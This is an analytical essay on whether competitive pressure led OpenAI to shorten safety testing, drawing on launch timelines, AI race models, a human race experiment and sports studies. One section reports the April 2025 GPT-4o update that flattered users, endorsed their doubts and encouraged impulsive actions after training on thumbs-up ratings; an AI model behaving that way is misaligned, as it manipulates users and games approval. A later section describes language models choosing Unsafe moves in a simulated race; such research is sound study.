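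OpenAI's lead in users was much wider. ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot throughout 2024 and 2025, and by October 2024 OpenAI said it was serving hundreds of millions of people. If its managers cared mainly about users, they were far ahead in 2024, and both the close-race and the lagging hypotheses imply little corner-cutting. The hurried tests of GPT-4o would then count against both. But managers also care whether a lead will last. Altman declared a code red over ChatGPT in December 2025, despite its wide lead, because he thought Google's better model put it at risk.

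The public couldn't see how loyal users were or what models companies hadn't released, so it had to judge who was ahead from companies' own benchmark tables and sites such as LMArena, where Google led after releasing Gemini 3 Pro. These sources often disagreed. On 4 September, the day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later it ranked them level, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task. OpenAI described Astra's results as state of the art. Lee found Astra ahead in mathematics, with a score of 170, but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

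The same happened that autumn. Anthropic announced its new models on 9 November, eight days before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 69.9% to 65.5% on a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on a test of business tasks. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), those two models had the two highest ECI scores once both were out, but neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees.

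For GPT-4o, though, the choice of measure matters less. The version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google released on 14 May 2024, the day of its conference, scored 127.1, below even GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI lost the lead 38 days after launching GPT-4o, to Anthropic rather than Google. At the launch, OpenAI was level or slightly ahead in public models and far ahead in users, and its leaders were defending against a story about Google that the scores don't support. GPT-4o is the best example of a company hurrying while narrowly ahead, but OpenAI's position is also less certain at this launch than at the other four.

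### Investors

Investors influenced the launch of o1-preview more than that of GPT-4o. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and was said to be losing billions of dollars a year. A source told Axios that OpenAI had promised investors it would become more fully for-profit within two years or return their money. The promise didn't require OpenAI to launch any model, but it gave the company a strong reason not to disappoint its investors.

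This pressure is hard to separate from race position, since Altman reportedly wanted to convince investors that OpenAI was ahead. Anyone comparing public models that September might have doubted it, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been ahead for 84 days. OpenAI also had a much better model that investors couldn't yet use, and Altman would have had nothing to launch without it.

Fundraising is a weaker explanation for the differences between later launches, because OpenAI was raising money so often. It announced a $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation on 31 March 2025. It launched o3 16 days later, so it no longer needed the launch to win over those investors. The money might still have raised expectations, but no one has reported that investors influenced o3's launch date.

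### The loss of safety staff

Nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the six months before October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Over about ten months, the company grew from fewer than 800 employees to almost 1,800. Many of the new employees worked in product management, sales and other commercial jobs. One source noticed fewer conversations about research and more about products. Axios reported that arguments over speed and safety had become louder and more frequent since Altman's return in November 2023, and that the product teams seemed to be winning most of them. OpenAI denied that it was making safety a lower priority.

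These departures can't explain much about GPT-4o, because Leike resigned just after its launch and many of the others left later. Some of them may have left because of how OpenAI handled GPT-4o, in which case the haste caused the departures. The departures are a better explanation for o1-preview, since by September OpenAI had fewer safety researchers and presumably fewer people willing to object.

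Murati, who had sometimes delayed launches for safety testing, announced her departure on 25 September 2024, 13 days after o1-preview's launch. Altman told staff that he would oversee the technical teams for the time being. METR had six days with o1-preview, at least 15 with o3 and four weeks with GPT-5. If the loss of people like Murati were the main cause of short testing, the later models should have had the least time, so these figures are fair evidence against that explanation, at least for outside testing. The time spent on OpenAI's own tests may have changed differently, because those tests depend more on how many people it has to run them.

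### Smaller steps between models

A lab that releases models more often makes less progress with each one, and might reasonably test each for less time. GPT-4 scored about 13 points above the earliest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Epoch rates, while GPT-4o scored 1.2 points above GPT-4 Turbo. The smaller gain could justify much shorter tests for GPT-4o, even if OpenAI had no competitors.

If OpenAI had matched its testing to the size of each improvement, METR would have had far longer than six days with o1-preview. That model was 6.7 points better than the GPT-4o of August 2024, more than five times the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, and it also worked in a new way. METR had at least 15 days with o3, which was only 4.4 points better than o1.

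ECI points don't measure danger, however. A model can gain several points by getting better at mathematics without becoming any more useful to someone planning a biological attack. GPT-4o's voice features brought new risks that the index doesn't cover, and OpenAI held those features back.

When new models come out often, a lab that tests for longer is also more likely to fall behind. Since GPT-4, the typical record-setting model has kept the top score for about seven weeks. A lab that spent six months testing a finished model, as the Financial Times reported for GPT-4, might see the record broken three times before it could launch. But Epoch AI counts every improvement as a new record, even when OpenAI beat its own model. From April to November 2025, OpenAI held the lead for 216 days with four successive models. It could have tested o3-pro or GPT-5 for longer without losing its place on the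 index, though it couldn't know how long its rivals would take.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One failure in this period happened without any reported deadline from a rival. On 25 April 2025, nine days after o3's launch, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

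On 2 May, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong. The company had made several changes to the model's training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch review, so its managers had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. They launched the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

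More days of the same tests would probably not have helped, because the testers had already noticed something and the managers gave more weight to users' approval. Competition for users may have made the managers value that approval too highly, but any company with a popular product has reason to do so. This gives some support to the other-causes hypothesis. The failure also differs from shortening tests for catastrophic risks. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, and the company might have left out any pressure its managers felt from rivals.

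### Which explanations can the launches separate?

GPT-4o's launch coincided with Google's conference but no reported funding round, while o1-preview's coincided with a funding round but no reported rival event. Both were rushed, so neither a rival's event nor a funding round is necessary for a rushed launch. If only one of these pressures mattered, one of the two launches would need another explanation.

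The size of the gap alone doesn't predict METR's testing windows either. OpenAI had a narrow lead before releasing both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In Epoch's later edition, o1 was 0.9 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet just before GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and o3-pro was 0.6 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4 just before GPT-5 came out that August. METR got its checkpoint of GPT-4.5 seven days before the release but had access to GPT-5 for four weeks. The launches differed in other ways, and GPT-4.5 scored well below o1, so it wasn't an attempt to extend OpenAI's lead. Even so, OpenAI evidently could give outsiders several weeks of access while its rivals were less than a point behind.

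We can't use these launches to separate the effect of the close race from that of anything else that has been constant since 2023. At every launch in the table, OpenAI was within three points of its best rival, but it was also a large commercial company run by Altman, with the results and routines of earlier tests to build on. The only examples of OpenAI with a wide lead are GPT-4 and the trial in India, from a time when the company was much smaller and had only just begun selling a chatbot to the public. The close-race hypothesis implies that a company far ahead would test for longer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but we would also expect longer testing from a company facing a large, unfamiliar step and less commercial pressure.

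The launches also don't show what OpenAI would do if it fell far behind. Its largest deficit was 2.9 points and lasted 23 days. OpenAI was therefore a close second before o3 and GPT-5.2, and both race hypotheses predict some haste in that position. Their predictions differ only for GPT-4o, when OpenAI's lead was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

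## What do models of technology races predict when the gap is small?

OpenAI's launches can't show how long the company would have tested GPT-4o if Google had been a year behind in May 2024. In a mathematical model, a theorist can change only the gap between two racers. The best-known model of an AI race supports the close-race hypothesis, but some theorists who changed its assumptions found races that are safest when the racers are level.

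### Why the leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

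A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival's win. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to e = 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the follower trails by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. By overtaking, the follower would get slightly less than s − Δ, its chance of avoiding a disaster. By letting the leader win, it would get (1 − e)s. So the follower has no reason to overtake as long as

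s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later derived the follower's choice too, as a special case of the more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The follower's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. The table gives both safety levels for e = 0.5.

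| Gap Δ | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The follower plans to take fewer precautions than the leader unless the gap is zero. But the leader always wins, so only the leader's corner-cutting can cause a disaster. The follower's recklessness matters as a threat, because if the follower were more careful, the leader could be more careful too and still win.

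At any given moment, the team that is behind cuts more corners than the leader, as the lagging hypothesis implies. But each team cuts more corners as the gap closes, which fits the close-race hypothesis. A follower that drops further back becomes safer, until it reaches 0.5. The question about OpenAI concerns one company over time, so here the model supports the close-race hypothesis.

When the teams are exactly level, a disaster is certain and both get nothing, though each would have got 0.5 if its rival had won safely. Neither can improve the outcome alone, because a team that became careful would lose to a rival that was still reckless. Lower enmity would help, because a leader is completely safe once its lead is at least as large as the enmity, e. With e = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough.

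### What if the teams can't see each other?

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it can't respond to the gap. With n teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, each chooses

s = min(1, x / (e(n − 1) + 1))

With two teams and e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.2, and any team with a capability of at least 1.5 chooses complete safety. Weak teams take the most risk because taking risks harms a team only if it wins, and weak teams seldom win. This resembles the lagging hypothesis, except that the team doesn't know whether it is behind. Two strong teams would both be careful even if their capabilities were equal.

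The strongest team still wins, so a disaster is likely only when all the teams are weak. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 4, the report's formulas give a chance of disaster of about 23% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 8% if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally increases the danger.

They also noted an exception when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each team knows only its own. In both examples, the teams would be safest if they didn't know any capabilities, including their own.

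### Adding luck

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who had rival states and military technology in mind, therefore made winning a matter of probability. If one state's score is k₁ and the other's is k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is near zero, winning is almost pure luck. As m grows, the competitor with the higher score comes closer to being certain to win, and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

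Luck makes a close race less dangerous, because a state gains less by sacrificing safety for a better score. If two states are exactly level, the payoffs imply that each chooses a safety of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1, where a higher m means luck matters less. With an enmity of 0.5, they take no risks if m is 4, but their safety falls to 0.4 if m is 10 and 0.1 if m is 40. Disaster is therefore certain in the simpler model only because the better score always wins.

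Luck also affects whether openness is dangerous. States cut corners on safety when they learn they are close, but feel less pressure to do so when they learn they are far apart. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, openness is riskier than secrecy when m is above about 6, and safer below that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A country that wrongly believes it is behind can behave like one that really is behind. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the model, and a missile build-up is better evidence of haste than of skipped safety work.

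They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, a state's precautions protect its rival as well as itself, but the rival may still win. If both states affect the risk equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if the winner's choice alone mattered. The exception is a state that would then have had more than enough incentive to be completely safe. This version of the model fits frontier labs better, since the lab that comes second also releases its model.

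### When the laggard is more dangerous

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), the effect of a small gap depends on how badly the laggard wants to win. Two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state decides whether to use the technology yet and, if so, whether to use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a less powerful one that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a shared disaster −1. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

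In one example from Stafford and colleagues, the most powerful version of a technology that a state can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time the state uses it, and the version one step below has a 1% chance. A state that has just started can build only a basic version. Because that is its most powerful version, the state has to accept the 11% risk if it wants to compete immediately. Once it catches up with the leader, it can build something equally effective with a 1% risk, so catching up makes a desperate laggard safer.

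A laggard that is less desperate waits until it has caught up. In that case the close race is riskier, because both states then use the technology. We can see when level states start taking risks by comparing their payoffs. If both wait, each has an even chance of eventually winning and expects −e/2. Let d be the chance that the safer version causes a disaster, and p the chance that using it ends the race, whether by a win or a disaster. Using it early pays if

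p × e/2 > d

When d is 1%, neither state takes any risk if p times e is 0.02 or less. Just above 0.02, a close race is riskier than one with a gap. Above a second, higher threshold, the laggard also uses the technology, and the race with a gap becomes the riskier one. These results hold only for certain combinations of risk and speed of progress, and Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium.

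They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level don't cheat if they are likely to be caught, and those far behind give up. A runner in between can still win, but only by cutting corners. So this version of the lagging hypothesis applies to capable states that are somewhat behind and hate losing, but not to distant followers in general.

In the model, states that are level in the race may compete with a less powerful but safer version of the technology because they understand it better. OpenAI's fallback for GPT-4o, an earlier version that it had already tested, resembled this safer version. OpenAI used the newer version and kept the older one in reserve, so its behaviour doesn't fit the case in which a close race makes everyone cautious.

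### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), players choose between SAFE and UNSAFE development in each round. Their position in the race plays no part in the model. A SAFE player pays a cost c and advances one step. An UNSAFE player pays nothing and advances s steps, where s (for speed) is greater than 1. Whoever is faster gets a small benefit b each round, and the first to complete W steps wins a large prize B. A player that is always UNSAFE has probability p of a setback that wipes out all its gains. A player that is UNSAFE half the time has half that risk.

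When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the small benefits. Two UNSAFE players finish s times as fast as two SAFE ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. They do worse than two SAFE players if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

But a SAFE player that meets an UNSAFE one gets nothing, while the UNSAFE one takes the whole prize. In Han and colleagues' simulations, players imitate whoever does better, and SAFE behaviour spreads only if

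p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If UNSAFE players are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, everyone would do better if all players were SAFE, but players drift towards UNSAFE. Below 33%, both players do better if they are both UNSAFE, despite the risk. The limits are the same whether the setback hurts only the UNSAFE player or both players.

In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize, and SAFE players can do well at levels of risk that would have made them lose a short race. One strategy starts SAFE and then copies the opponent's last move, so when one player cuts corners, the other can follow. A lab using that strategy would respond to how its rival tests its models, regardless of the gap between them. *To regulate or not* therefore doesn't help decide between the close-race and lagging hypotheses, but it gives a reason why labs might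 copy one another's short testing windows.

### Races without a finish line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single prize with continuing profits, because frontier labs earn money from every model. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. Safety improves at a steady rate that neither firm controls. When the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

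If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, restraint is stable but racing is not. In the restraint pattern, a leader advances to its preferred distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the follower always races. Firms that are level pause together when they are only slightly above the threshold, but race if they are too far above it. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends partly on what each firm expects of the other.

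Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed of development. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Keeping pace is better for both if the risk of disaster, suitably averaged over time, is greater than that. For example, if full-speed progress by both firms would raise their profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, keeping pace is better when the risk is above 5% a year.

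So a close race isn't necessarily reckless if a disaster would be bad enough for the racers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races at full speed but doesn't add to the danger while it stays behind, because only the most advanced firm's capabilities affect the risk. The firms choose how fast to develop AI, not how thoroughly to test it, so the model is more relevant to OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 than to the final week of testing for GPT-4o.

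Other recent models vary the number of firms or explain the pressure to race without assuming a particular gap. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and success is more likely to lead to disaster. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though success has a negative expected value.

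*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three obstacles to slowing down: a preference for earlier rewards, the harm that a firm's risks do to others, and the contest itself. The first would give even a lab with no rivals a reason to hurry, so impatience can be part of why a lab shortens a test in a close race.

### Is a shortened test an effort or a gamble?

Economists have studied two choices that racers can make, which depend in different ways on their position in the race. A racer can work harder, which moves it forward but uses more resources. It can also gamble by choosing a method whose results are more uncertain, even if they are no better on average.

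Racers gain the most from effort when they are close. Harris and Vickers wrote in 1987 about races in which firms watch each other's progress, and Fudenberg and Koh list how firms that fall behind become discouraged among the subjects of that research. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites a 2005 finding by Aghion and colleagues that innovation can rise and then fall as competition increases. That finding is about competition across markets and doesn't directly address the gap between two firms.

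Gambling helps most when a racer is behind. Suppose the final margin between two racers follows a bell curve around its expected value, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A racer can make an effort that adds one point to its expected margin, or take a gamble that leaves the expected margin unchanged but doubles the standard deviation. Its chances of winning are then as follows.

| Expected position | No change | With effort | With gamble |
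|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points ahead | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| Level | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 10 points behind | 2% | 4% | 16% |

Effort raises a tied racer's chance of winning by eight percentage points, but adds no more than about one point for a racer who is ahead or behind. The gamble doesn't help a tied racer and hurts the leader, but it makes a racer who is behind several times as likely to win.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar calculation for countries deciding whether to race or stop. When one country stops, racing adds most to the other's chance of winning if the two are nearly level. With uncertainty set at 0.15 in the model, racing raises that chance from 50% to 73% if the countries are level. If they are 0.45 apart, racing raises the leader's chance from 95% to 98%, or the laggard's from 5% to 12%.

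Shortening a test is mostly like adding effort, because it brings a launch forward by a known number of days. It also raises the chance of a harmful release, but taking that risk gives a laggard no chance of a breakthrough, since skipping a week of hacking tests can't make a model unexpectedly good. A lab that wanted to catch up by taking a risk would do better to try an unproven training method.

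A laggard may still skip the tests because it has less to lose. Suppose that winning is worth 100, and that skipping a test gives a racer one point but adds a 5% chance of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. Using the chances in the table, a level racer that skips the test gains about 5 on average, a laggard gains about 1, and a leader loses about 4. If a disaster also destroys existing business worth 50, the level racer still gains 2.5 by skipping, but the laggard loses about 1.4.

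For testing time, economic theory supports the close-race hypothesis somewhat better than the lagging hypothesis. The lagging hypothesis is most plausible for a lab with little to lose outside the race, which OpenAI has not been since ChatGPT became popular.

### Do the assumptions fit OpenAI?

The models differ in several assumptions that could change what they predict for OpenAI.

| Model | Reward | What racers know about each other | Who suffers from a disaster | Where the danger is greatest |
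|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One prize | Everything, or nothing | Everyone | Level teams if capabilities are known; weak teams if hidden |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | One prize, partly by luck | Everything, or nothing | Everyone | As above, but luck reduces it |
| Stafford and colleagues | One prize | Everything | Everyone, or only the user | A close race, or a gap if the laggard is capable and desperate |
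| Han and colleagues | Small benefits and a final prize | The rival's last move | The reckless player, or everyone | Short races, whatever the position |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuing profits | Everything, sometimes after a delay | Both firms | Capabilities far above the safety threshold |

No launch so far has ended the AI race. OpenAI lost and regained the top score on Epoch's index several times, and it sold products throughout. If a lab is harmed little when a rival wins one launch, its enmity for that launch is low, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts little corner-cutting even with a small lead. A manager who believes that one company will soon pull permanently ahead would think much more is at stake.

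We can test the race model against GPT-4o by measuring the lead in weeks. Suppose that each week of testing delays the launch by a week and makes it safer by the same amount. A leader then tests for its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, unless it reaches complete safety sooner. Before the launch, OpenAI's best public model was ahead by the equivalent of about six weeks of progress. OpenAI would therefore test for up to 12 weeks if e = 0.5, and up to six weeks at maximum enmity (e = 1).

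The final tests took about one week. That suggests OpenAI's managers thought the race was closer than the scores imply, which is quite possible given how uncertain the scores are. Or they may have been competing only for the week's headlines, a single prize that a one-day lead could decide. But the outside red teamers had about ten weeks, so the calculation fits only the testing that OpenAI left until last.

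Labs know each other's released models but can only guess at what their rivals are developing. In race theory, teams that can't see their rivals' capabilities judge their position by their own strength. If OpenAI's managers did the same, they should have been more careful than usual with o1-preview, which was much better than any public model. But METR had only six days to test it. The funding round may explain the short testing period better than the race does.

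The theorists disagree about whether more openness would help. Armstrong and colleagues expect labs that learn they are equally advanced to cut more corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can break a pause and build up a lead before its rival notices. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in 2026 could make pauses easier to keep if they let each company see whether the other was pausing, but they might also reveal how close the race was.

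Most of these models assume that a disaster hurts the racers themselves. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still held when a disaster hurt only the state that caused it, except that the leader no longer had to hurry to forestall a reckless rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that a "saviour premium" can arise when racers invest differently in safety, so a lab that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's might hurry for the sake of safety.

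The maker of a badly tested chatbot may face lawsuits and lose customers, but most of the people harmed are users or outsiders with no say in the launch. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. A lab that ignored that harm could skimp on testing whatever its position in the race, if it expected other people to bear the harm.

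## What do experiments and sporting contests show about leaders and those behind?

Experimenters can pay people to race and watch how strongly they react to a narrow gap, which theorists have to assume. Fernández Domingos and Han did this with a two-player AI race and concluded that falling behind drives unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, this counts against the idea that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o because it was only just ahead.

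### An AI race for two players

Between June 2024 and July 2025, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched participants anonymously in pairs, and each person played a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more per round than a Safe one, whatever the rival did.

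The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players never knew which round would be the last. When it ended, the player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

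Two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn £1.18 each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect £1.22 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54p if it was 60% and 14p if it was 90%. Players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time, on average, in both riskier versions, compared with 64% in the 10% version.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how they raced. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and its players differed in more than the risk they faced. For example, 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

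Even at 90%, there was a strong reason to play Unsafe occasionally. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe finishes level, shares the prize and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, runs only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

### Did falling behind make players less safe?

The evidence about race position comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their registered predictions failed. They examined 2,888 decisions by 338 players, leaving out the first round, when nobody is ahead.

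The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. A rival's Unsafe move is associated with a rise in a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from, for example, 50% to 65% (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) when the analysis accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others overall. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs, though players copying each other early on could also have created those differences.

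The evidence on race position is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice, the figure is 0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). The kind of analysis Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives a similar effect that just misses significance (p = 0.064).

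The effect of a lead also depends on the previous round. If a player had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the estimated effect of each step of lead increases by 0.466, changing from negative to positive. The table gives the effect in all four situations. The last column shows how a one-step lead would affect a player who had an even chance of choosing Unsafe when tied.

| Previous round | Effect of each step ahead, in log-odds | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
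|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only the player played Unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The last three effects are sums of the published coefficients, so they have no margins of error. But they show that the headline result applies mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, which was true for only a minority of decisions. Players who had just chosen Unsafe didn't become more careful when they were ahead. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single average effect of position, leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The title of their paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, therefore claims more than the data support.

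A lead might still make people more careful, even if the average doesn't show it. Unsafe moves are faster, so people inclined to play Unsafe tend to get ahead, and their habits could hide the effect of a lead. An experiment could separate that effect from players' habits by giving some players a head start at random, but in this one all players started level.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to win gained 1.4 points from every Unsafe move and risked nothing. A lab that comes second can still suffer if its release causes harm, so even a much stronger result would have been weaker evidence about OpenAI than about a company with nothing to lose.

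### Could the experiment have detected a close-race effect?

Fernández Domingos and Han fitted straight-line effects of race position, in which each extra step ahead changes the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by the same amount. The close-race hypothesis implies instead that Unsafe choices are most common when players are level. Suppose players chose Unsafe 70% of the time when level and 50% of the time when two steps ahead or behind. A straight line fitted to those figures would be flat, and an analyst might conclude that position made no difference.

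To find such a peak, the analysis would need to include the size of the gap regardless of who was ahead, or the square of the gap. Neither the paper nor its supplement does this. The supplement repeats the main analysis without a pair that dropped out and reports the effects of age, sex, nationality and risk preference, but it still fits a straight line.

Fernández Domingos and Han say that players seemed more likely to choose Unsafe once they had fallen far enough behind. That would favour the lagging hypothesis, but they treat it as an impression and leave it out of their model of the game for simplicity. So the experiment offers some tentative support for the lagging hypothesis and hardly any evidence for or against the close-race hypothesis.

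Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used the same data and reproduced the main coefficients almost exactly. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the paper's authors, so this is a check of the calculations, not an independent replication.

Pham and colleagues also tried to predict people's choices with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and can detect a peak. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in its predictions and the gap between the players for 14%. These shares don't show whether Unsafe play peaked when players were level. The method's balanced accuracy was only 54%, where guessing would give 50%. People's choices in a given round seem to have depended mostly on things other than the state of the race.

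### AI agents in the same race

Pham and colleagues then had language models play the race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Like people, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reacted mostly to the rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players.

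In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading, 30% in the middle and 33% when last, which fits the lagging hypothesis. But when the prompt described the model as willing to take large risks, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading, 54% in the middle and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because Unsafe moves put a player in front. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position when the prompt didn't specify an attitude to risk.

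These races don't test the close-race hypothesis either, because Pham and colleagues counted players tied for first place as leaders. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race. The results may be useful to someone who wants AI agents to make competitive decisions, but they are little evidence of how a lab's managers behave.

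### Racing drivers with rivals close behind

Sport offers better evidence about threatened leaders, because professionals compete for large rewards and everyone can see the standings. In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied races from 1990 to 2003 in the Winston Cup, then the top series in American stock car racing. They measured "crowding from below" as the number of competitors who could overtake a driver in the rankings, and estimated how it affected the driver's chance of crashing in a race.

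Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals were close enough to displace them. Close rivals above them had a smaller effect. Drivers therefore seem to have taken more risks to defend a place than to gain one, which is consistent with OpenAI rushing GPT-4o to protect a narrow lead. Close rivals below also had the largest effect when the rankings changed little from race to race. OpenAI's position was similarly stable before GPT-4o's launch, since it had seldom lost the top score on Epoch's index.

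Drivers with similar results probably drive at similar speeds, so they may spend more of each race near one another and crash more as a result. But that should apply equally to rivals just above and just below a driver, so it can't easily explain why the rivals below mattered more.

The study has two other limits. A crash doesn't prove that a driver was careless, because someone else's mistake can cause it. Also, the threatened drivers weren't necessarily leading the championship. A driver in twelfth place can have several rivals close behind, so the finding concerns the fear of losing any place.

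Piezunka and colleagues (2018) studied collisions between Formula One drivers. According to Henrich Greve, who studies organisations, they found that drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status, and more so when they ranked high and the season was nearly over. This fits the close-race hypothesis, though similar drivers may simply dislike giving way to each other.

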